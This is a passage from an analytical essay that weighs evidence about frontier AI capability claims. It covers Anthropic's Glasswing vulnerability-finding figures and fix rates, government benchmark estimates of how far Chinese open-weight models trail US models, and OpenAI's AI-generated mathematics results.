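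AISLE's record with real software is better evidence that Mythos is not unique. By April, AISLE had used models from several companies, including Anthropic, to find more than 180 flaws in over 30 projects, all confirmed by outsiders. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counted three publicly recorded FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle, after the showcased ones had been fixed. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes sweeping a thousand-file program with small models in ten minutes on a laptop, which is evidence of speed more than of accuracy.

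AISLE sells such a system, so the conclusion that the system matters more than the model suits its business, just as the opposite conclusion suits Anthropic's. Fort published the full transcripts and the unfavourable rerun, so readers can check most of his argument. He also limits that argument, accepting that the larger model stands apart in writing exploits. None of the small models found Mythos Preview's way around one practical obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw.

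### Better searching or more searching

After Project Glasswing began, recorded high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 participating organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model had not found entirely new kinds of flaw. Anthropic gave these partners free credits, and Epoch advises against treating the partners as neutral.

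The increase could have come from a better model or from more searching. An increase of 262% means the organisations found 3.6 times as many flaws. If they tripled their effort, they would have needed to find only about 20% more flaws per unit of effort than before. If they increased it tenfold, the model might have been no better per unit of effort than its predecessors. Nobody has published how much the 21 organisations spent on searching before and after April, so the count is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

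A fair test would give the old and new models the same code and the same budget. Anthropic came close when it ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest severity levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. But Fort puts the price of Mythos Preview at several times that of Opus 4.6, so it may have found no more low-level crashes per dollar. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

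Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was on a fixed budget. It thought the clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. These gains are useful because people have to check what the model reports.

### From one small flaw in curl to a serious one

Curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, was an unusually hard test because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, and the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists the other four as three false alarms and one ordinary bug, while Epoch counts all four as false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced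 problems than earlier tools had.

The curl result is consistent with those from the 21 organisations. A program that people and machines have already searched thoroughly has few easy flaws left, so even a much better searcher may find little. Most software has had far less scrutiny. The curl result counts against the idea that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws that no earlier tool could, but it is weak evidence of how many flaws the model would find in other software.

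On 15 September Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that it had found with a new scanning service. Stenberg describes the flaw as among the worst in curl in a long time, although he thinks a successful attack would be extremely difficult. Mythos Preview had missed it in the spring, unless someone introduced it over the summer.

In November the same service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). It rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers had by then rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. They had therefore rejected 76% of the reports they had assessed.

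A rejected report can still be accurate. Curl's maintainers complain of reports about sequences of commands that no real user would enter. The program does behave oddly when given them, but nobody is at risk. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the reports he received from people using AI were "typically accurate and correct". His larger complaint was that there were too many for a small team.

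### Counting the fixes in November

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, while software makers worked through the reports. Epoch describes it as modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on one test of complete simulated attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. By October, security professionals could apply for access to Mythos 5.1.

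Fixes came more slowly. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, has a record of the figures that Anthropic's public dashboard showed in May. Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

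A week later VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, published a much less favorable count. It found that only 217 flaws had been fixed and another 4,866 were with maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had withdrawn 419 findings and marked 1,654 as duplicates.

Both 629 and 217 come from Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the larger figure counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The smaller one counts only entries marked "fixed" in a separate ledger. The ledger seems to lag well behind. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in it between early September and early November, while the dashboard total rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

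The fix rate also depends on the denominator. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which nobody had yet checked.

| | As a share of all candidates | As a share of flaws reported to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 fixed according to the dashboard | 1.7% | 12.4% |

None of these percentages measures how good the model is at finding flaws. Maintainers cannot fix a flaw they have not heard about, and many are volunteers with more reports than they can handle. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its own capacity to check findings was the bottleneck. The low fix rate is better evidence that Glasswing had not yet made open-source software much safer, though it is incomplete because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without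 appearing on the dashboard.

The share of valid findings is better evidence of ability. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them. VulnCheck doubts this figure because of the many duplicates and withdrawals, but Anthropic counts a duplicate as valid because the flaw is real even if someone else has already reported it. The greater weakness is that the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this independent check.

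VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been overstated. But defenders report flaws privately so that software makers can fix them before attackers find out. We would expect little exploitation if the flaws were useless to attackers, but also if the programme was working.

### Which early readings held up

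Some early readers took the announcement as a reason to act immediately. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk. Later tests supported that concern for exploit writing and attacks on poorly defended networks. They did not show whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems, because AISI had not tested it against any.

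In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) took the opposite view, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and saying it was simply untrue that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. He was right that outsiders could not check most of what Anthropic said, as Carlini and colleagues had conceded. But that does not prove Mythos was no better, and the comparison on 7,000 starting points suggests it had some advantage, at least before allowing for cost. His objection also does not address exploit writing, where the evidence for a leap was strongest.

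Anthropic's technical post was more restrained about Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities than much of the reaction to it. Carlini and colleagues told defenders that models already on sale were "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" and that Opus 4.6 had found serious ones almost everywhere they looked. Anyone who read that passage would have been less surprised by AISLE's results.

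The claim that Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws needs adjusting, because Claude tends to rate flaws as more severe than software maintainers do. By 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. In September Garrity compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%, so the maintainers must have downgraded at least 44% of the flaws that Claude considered serious. Reducing the May total by 44% would leave about 5,600. The flaws with both ratings are not a random sample, and some of the total will be duplicates or false alarms, but the number of serious flaws would probably still be in the thousands.

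## Chinese models and the government testers

Claude Mythos Preview was hard to judge because few outsiders could use it. China's leading AI companies, by contrast, have mostly published their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Even so, estimates of how far China trails the United States have ranged from two months to most of a year, mainly because testers use different tests.

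### DeepSeek R1 and the $6 million figure

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 reasoned through a problem before answering, and in DeepSeek's own tests it roughly matched o1. A week later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Much of the alarm came from a training cost of under $6 million. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) describes this as the cost of V3, an earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1, but many people took it as the cost of building R1. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek's report on V3 assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of $5.576 million.

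DeepSeek said in the same report that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million in total at $30,000 each. R1's extra training added little, at $294,000 by DeepSeek's later account. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* compares the V3 figure with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same costs, and OpenAI has published no breakdown.

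The number was accurate and DeepSeek had disclosed its main limit, but the qualification got lost as other people repeated the figure. Dismissing R1 because of the misleading headline would have been a worse mistake. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 9.8 months behind the first US model to reach its level on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. R1 came out less than four weeks after V3, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 130 days behind on a related index. JPMorganChase's analysts, in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), describe R1 as a "forcing event" that revealed a much narrower gap than many people had expected.

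### Two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, evaluated it that month. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It noted that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old.

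DeepSeek's own estimate of its lag was longer than the two months its benchmark results implied. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wrote that V4's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that it trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* calls this assessment candid and unusual for a product launch. DeepSeek's estimate is still two to five months shorter than CAISI's estimate of eight months, and the lag implied by the benchmark results is six months shorter.

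The scores don't seem to be in dispute. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it was running the model properly. As with the scores OpenAI chose for o3, the disagreement is about what accurate results represent. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it could not drop those on which V4 did well. Two of the nine tests used non-public questions.

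### Turning test scores into one number

To combine the nine tests, CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who have answered exam questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The method therefore assumes that the ratio between two models' odds of success is the same on every task.

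CAISI converts θ to a scale like chess ratings, on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds. GPT-5.5, the best US model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. Each score has an error of plus or minus 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true factor is probably between 11 and 18.

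This does not mean that GPT-5.5 solves 14 times as many tasks.

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance, if its odds are 14 times as high |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The difference is largest on tasks that V4 solves some of the time and almost disappears on easy ones. Whole benchmarks show smaller differences than the factor of 14 suggests, because most mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose both models always solve a third of the tasks and never solve another third, while on the rest V4 succeeds 50% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%. V4 would score 50% overall and GPT-5.5 about 64%, and the odds of those scores would differ by a factor of only 1.8.

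Points can also be converted into months. If the US frontier rose from about 800 to 1260 in eight months, it gained roughly 57 points a month. At that rate, the statistical error in V4's score equals only about two weeks of progress either way, and the choice of tests matters much more.

### Where V4 kept up and where it fell behind

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
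|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Not public | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Not public | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |

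V4 scored six points below GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 34 points below it on PortBench. CAISI built PortBench itself, and the benchmark requires a model to rewrite a working program in a different programming language. The score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

These scores are weak evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on public test questions or very similar ones, though they cannot rule it out. Such training could explain V4's pattern of scores, because it would raise the public scores without making the model better at new tasks. But V4 also did badly on the hacking exercises, which are public. And GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper model from OpenAI, has almost the same pattern, with 73% on the public software test and 41% on PortBench, so V4's pattern needs no explanation specific to DeepSeek. PortBench may simply be better at separating good models from the best ones, since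 all four models are within three points of one another on the school mathematics test.

The estimate also depends on CAISI's decision to give five fields equal weight. V4 was tested only once on abstract reasoning and once on hacking, so those two tests would count for about two-fifths of its result, and PortBench for another tenth. Half of the weight would come from the three tests on which V4 was furthest behind. V4 is 20 points behind GPT-5.5 when the raw scores are averaged by field, and 14 points behind when all nine tests count equally. Neither average suits every purpose, since a school choosing a mathematics tutor could reasonably ignore the hacking exercises that a government worried about cyberattacks might care about almost exclusively.

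### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In June 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar amounts of text to reach an answer. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But it scored 42% on PortBench, slightly below V4 and well below the older Opus 4.6, which scored 60%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to the six-month-old GPT-5.2, and similar in hacking ability to the four-month-old Opus 4.6.

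On public tests GLM-5.2 again looked much closer to the frontier. It scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, half a point more than Opus 4.8. The same pattern had already appeared in November 2025, when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 93% on one of two sets of mathematics problems, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but only 40% on a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73% for GPT-5.

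Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead was "gone". Its main evidence was Kimi K3's ranking on Arena, the leaderboard formerly called LMArena. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol there at front-end coding (building the parts of a website or program that users see) and ranked above Opus 4.8 for text. Meta's experiment with Llama 4 had already shown how much a chatty style could raise a model's Arena rating.

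A week later the British and American governments published a joint test of the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the best US models.

| | Kimi K3 | Best US models, on average | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a simulated network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Chrome flaws (out of 41) exploited to run code of the model's choosing | 0 | 20 | 0 |

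The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the zero for GLM-5.2. A model that fails on all 41 flaws could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a score that gives credit for partial progress on the same 41 flaws. Kimi K3 got 32.2%, and the top US models averaged 76.2%.

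Kimi K3 scored well below the best American models in July, but close to where they had been in the spring. The simulated network was The Last Ones. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on it, and the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview had averaged 22. The US frontier therefore probably passed Kimi K3's 17 steps between February and April, three to five months before Kimi K3 appeared. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which no model had done before April.

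### Why the cases do not give a fixed discount

The cases don't support adding a fixed correction, such as four months, to the lag implied by a Chinese company's results. V4's benchmark results implied a lag of two months and CAISI found eight, a difference of six months. DeepSeek's written estimate for the same model was off by as little as two months. Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.2 covered only coding, while CAISI's six-month estimate also covered mathematics and science. For Kimi K3, reporters made the boldest claim, and the governments tested only hacking.

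These three cases are also not independent. CAISI took part in all of the tests and used PortBench for two of the models and the Chrome flaws for two. If PortBench suits American models, it would make both V4 and GLM-5.2 look worse than they are.

The evidence does support a more limited conclusion, that the measured lag depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, found that open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. This agrees with CAISI's results in direction and roughly in size. Developers did not choose the tests, so choosing flattering ones can't fully explain the difference. Some of it could come from training on public questions, and some from private tests being newer and harder. An estimator should expect a bigger lag on new, difficult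 tasks than on familiar ones, but should estimate its size from tests of the task in question.

### Doubts about the government tests

Anyone can download V4 and repeat seven of CAISI's nine tests, but outsiders can't check the other two, which use non-public questions and had a large effect on the result. CAISI has promised to describe PortBench in detail, though a description won't let others score the model on it. The LessWrong analysis helps more, because its data and code are public and it found a similar gap on other private tests. CAISI could go further by letting a body outside the US government run PortBench on a few models and publish the scores.

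CAISI also works for a government with a stake in the answer. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". Congressman Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a critic's essay, calls the evaluation a "hit piece". China has an interest too, and in October 2026 the state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A gap of 3% and a lag of many months can both be accurate, because scores bunch together on tests where every good model gets close to full marks.

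The US government's interest could bias estimates in either direction. A large American lead suggests that the government's policies are working, whereas a small one is a better argument for more spending or tighter controls on chip exports. The Air Force's interest in the missile gap was simpler, since only a strong enemy helped its budget. CAISI has published findings unfavorable to American companies. It found that V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests, and that Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. It committed to its tests in advance, and for Kimi K3 it shared the work with a British institute. This doesn't prove that its choice of tests was neutral, but it is better protection against bias than most company announcements offer.

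Weak elicitation is a more serious problem, because it could unintentionally make Chinese models look worse than they are. CAISI ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproducing the GPQA-Diamond score was a good check that the model worked. But GPQA-Diamond only requires answering questions, while PortBench and the hacking exercises require a model to work for a long time with tools. For these, CAISI used one standard set of procedures for every model, with a fixed computing budget. Procedures tailored to V4 might have raised its scores. A prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10%.

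Doubling a model's odds of success on every task raises it 120 points on the scale, or about two months of progress at 57 points a month. If better procedures had doubled V4's odds and done nothing for the American models, its lag would have been about six months instead of eight. To cut the lag to two months, they would have had to multiply its odds by about seven. A gain that large is unlikely across all five fields, although better tools and procedures once raised GPT-4 Turbo's odds on software exploits by an even larger factor.

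For the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 tests, American companies supplied versions of their closed models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. This is the right choice for estimating what each country's developers can build, but it overstates the American lead for ordinary users, who get the American models with the safeguards on.

All of these comparisons measure models that somebody outside the developer could use, but companies in both countries also have models that no outsider can use. If American developers keep a new model inside the company for m months before release, and Chinese developers do so for n months, the true lag between the dates when they first reached a given level is the measured lag plus m − n. For example, if the measured lag were eight months, and American developers held models back for four months and Chinese developers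 for one, the true lag would be 11 months. If both held their models back equally long, it would still be eight. Outsiders don't have good figures for m or n.

### The lag in December 2026

The heads of national security policy at the two leading American companies gave their own estimates in the summer, soon after Kimi K3 appeared. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months, and Sasha Baker of OpenAI put it at about six. Chhabra thought it could be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies stopped distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers). Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, and Chhabra was arguing for export controls, so his 18-month figure needs more support than he gave it. But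 six to nine months is close to what CAISI found for V4 and GLM-5.2.

Indexes built largely from public tests give shorter lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag for the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

| Source | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
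| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |

CAISI's measure put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier than V4 had been, but the public index put it further away. The index put V4 about two months behind, the same estimate that DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks gave, although DeepSeek had no say in what the index included.

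Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that until the weights were published, nobody outside the company could download the model to check its figures. But it was already available through Moonshot's own service, and Artificial Analysis had tested it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index.

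Raschka measures the lag from the day a model's weights become public back to the day a closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old on 4 November. Counting from the October announcement gives a lag of 52 days, which is the better figure for comparing the companies. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed and no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag quoted without a date can therefore be off by a month or more. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

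Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores on hacking tests may understate what Moonshot can do. Maier reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A low score for the released model would therefore not show that Moonshot couldn't build a more dangerous one.

Measures of open-weight models also leave out Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max. Government testers can't run these models on their own machines, as they did with V4. If more Chinese companies stop publishing weights, estimates of the lag will depend more on what those companies choose to show.

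### What US intelligence agencies have said in public

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three annual threat assessments by the American intelligence agencies. In 2024 the agencies wrote that AI was "moving into its industrial age" and mentioned how it might help China's and Russia's armed forces. In 2025 they described a Chinese national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. In March 2026 they called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and stressed how widely it was using the technology at home and abroad, helped by its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships.

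These judgements, at least as Defense One reports them, are about China's ambitions and its use of AI, and include no estimate of how capable Chinese models are or how many months they trail American ones. JPMorganChase argues that how widely AI is used may matter as much as how advanced it is, because China is betting on spreading cheap, good-enough models through its economy. A country could be eight months behind on PortBench and still gain more from AI than a leading country that used it less. But vague assessments are hard to correct. Historians can tell that the Air Force's forecasts of Soviet missiles were wrong by a factor of three or more only because the forecasts included numbers and dates.

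## Mathematical results from unreleased models

Anyone who has a proof can check it without access to the model that produced it, whereas government testers have to run a model before they can score it. If the proof is in Lean, they also need little trust in the checker, because a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. People still have to confirm that the theorem, as written in code, is the one mathematicians meant, but the statement may take only a few lines even when the proof takes millions.

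A valid proof is a success however many attempts failed first, but what readers can infer about the system from it depends on what else the company discloses. Companies disclosed very different amounts between July 2025 and November 2026.

### Gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. According to Scientific American, contestants get six problems over two days, each worth seven points and requiring a written proof that can run to several pages. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased system had solved five of the six. Both systems scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

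Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and had to agree on every score. The contest's coordinators graded Google's proofs by the criteria they use for students. Google's arrangement protected better against lenient marking, because OpenAI had picked its own graders. But the difference mattered less than it would have for most test scores, because both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician could check them.

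The grades did not show how the systems had found the proofs. Both companies said their systems had kept to the students' time limit and worked in ordinary language. Google disclosed that its system explored several solutions in parallel, and that it had given the system good solutions to other problems and general hints about Olympiad questions. OpenAI called its system a general-purpose reasoning model. Neither company said how much computing it had used or how many solutions its system had generated and discarded. Gregor Dolinar, the contest's president, said the organisers could not verify how much computing the systems had used or whether people had helped.

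The contest set the problems, so neither company could hide its failure on the sixth. But either could have kept quiet if its system had done badly, so the two gold medals are weak evidence of how other companies' systems would have done.

### The missing denominator in August 2026

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a harder test called First Proof, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. They gave AI systems a week to solve ten unpublished problems from their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports running an internal model on all ten. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first claimed that the model had solved six, then said it had probably solved at least five. The count could change because checking the proofs required expert reviewers. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere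 from about 19% to 81%, but outsiders, rather than OpenAI, chose the problems.

OpenAI chose the problems for its next announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented ten new results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. It put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each. Willison (2026), who took the $2,000 to be the cost of each result, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. On 2 September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of about 2%.

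Nobody has confirmed the rumour. If it is true, and each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent about $100,000 in all, or $10,000 per result. That is 50 times the apparent cost per result, but still not much for a problem on which mathematicians had made no progress in a decade.

A company with a 2% success rate can still produce many results by trying thousands of problems. At that rate, a list of 4,000 would produce 80 results. By OpenAI's account, its agents had the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, three days after the Mastodon post. An estimator was right to ask for the denominator, but one who stopped paying attention because the rate was only 2% would have been badly surprised by the proof.

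### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 consisted of 722 manuscripts, most of them produced from a single prompt. OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried. It reported solutions or progress on 372 of roughly 4,000, or about 9%.

That rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the release in its first four days. By their count, OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%, and 42% had a complete Lean proof.

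| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of the 4,000 tried |
|---|---|---|
| Any solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution or special case | About 335 | 8.4% |
| Full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof by 10 October | About 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is too strict a measure of what the model got right, because translating a proof into Lean can take more work than writing it. Epoch AI cites an earlier OpenAI proof, on a geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős, that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Much of that code covered a deep known result that nobody had yet put into Lean. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. In November the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, put the share of papers with checkable code at about 45%.

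Papers without Lean proofs can contain ordinary mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. These 17 are about 2% of the 722 manuscripts, but readers had had only four days to check them, so the final share will probably be higher.

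The withdrawals also show that the successes are not independent. The model's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. An error in either could invalidate the paper's result.

### What a rate of 9% leaves out

OpenAI could have raised its model's success rate by trying easier problems, or lowered it by trying harder ones. Leech and colleagues found that the results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If OpenAI tried all 500, its model succeeded on 18% of them and 8% of the other 3,500. If it tried fewer than 500, the difference is larger. So OpenAI does not seem to have padded its total with obscure problems. Important problems may have more literature for a model to draw on,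 and some got special treatment. For example, OpenAI said that its most striking result, on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure.

Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two lists of problems may have had little in common, so this does not mean the model had become worse by October.

The 9% figure also doesn't show how often the model would solve the same problem again. The model may solve 9% of such problems every time and the rest never, or it may have a 9% chance on each problem every time it tries, in which case ten attempts at every problem would solve roughly 60% of them. Spending more on repeated attempts would help OpenAI much more in the second case. The company could find out which is closer to the truth by rerunning the model on a random sample of the problems it failed to solve.

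As in August, the cost is uncertain because the time spent on failures is unknown. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues price, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000. If the failures took as long, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours in all, which is 32 hours and roughly $1,000 to $11,000 per result. But it may have stopped hopeless attempts early, or let them run longer because nothing had worked. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says that the company spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes effort alone.

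The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, the procedure or the training. He was wrong about the failure rate, since OpenAI had published the number of problems it tried. His complaints about the procedure and the training were fair. OpenAI supplied prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Marcus concluded that the system could be a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean in a field where answers are easy to verify.

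In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, the mathematicians' advisory group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. OpenAI declined, saying these tests help it build better tools for science. It added that it was working to release the model responsibly. The group's request makes sense for people who care about how mathematics gets done, but if OpenAI had complied by keeping the model private and untested, forecasters would have lost some of their best evidence of what an internal model can do.

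### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the zeta function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If true, it would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. OpenAI's October result proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction" (quoted in Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

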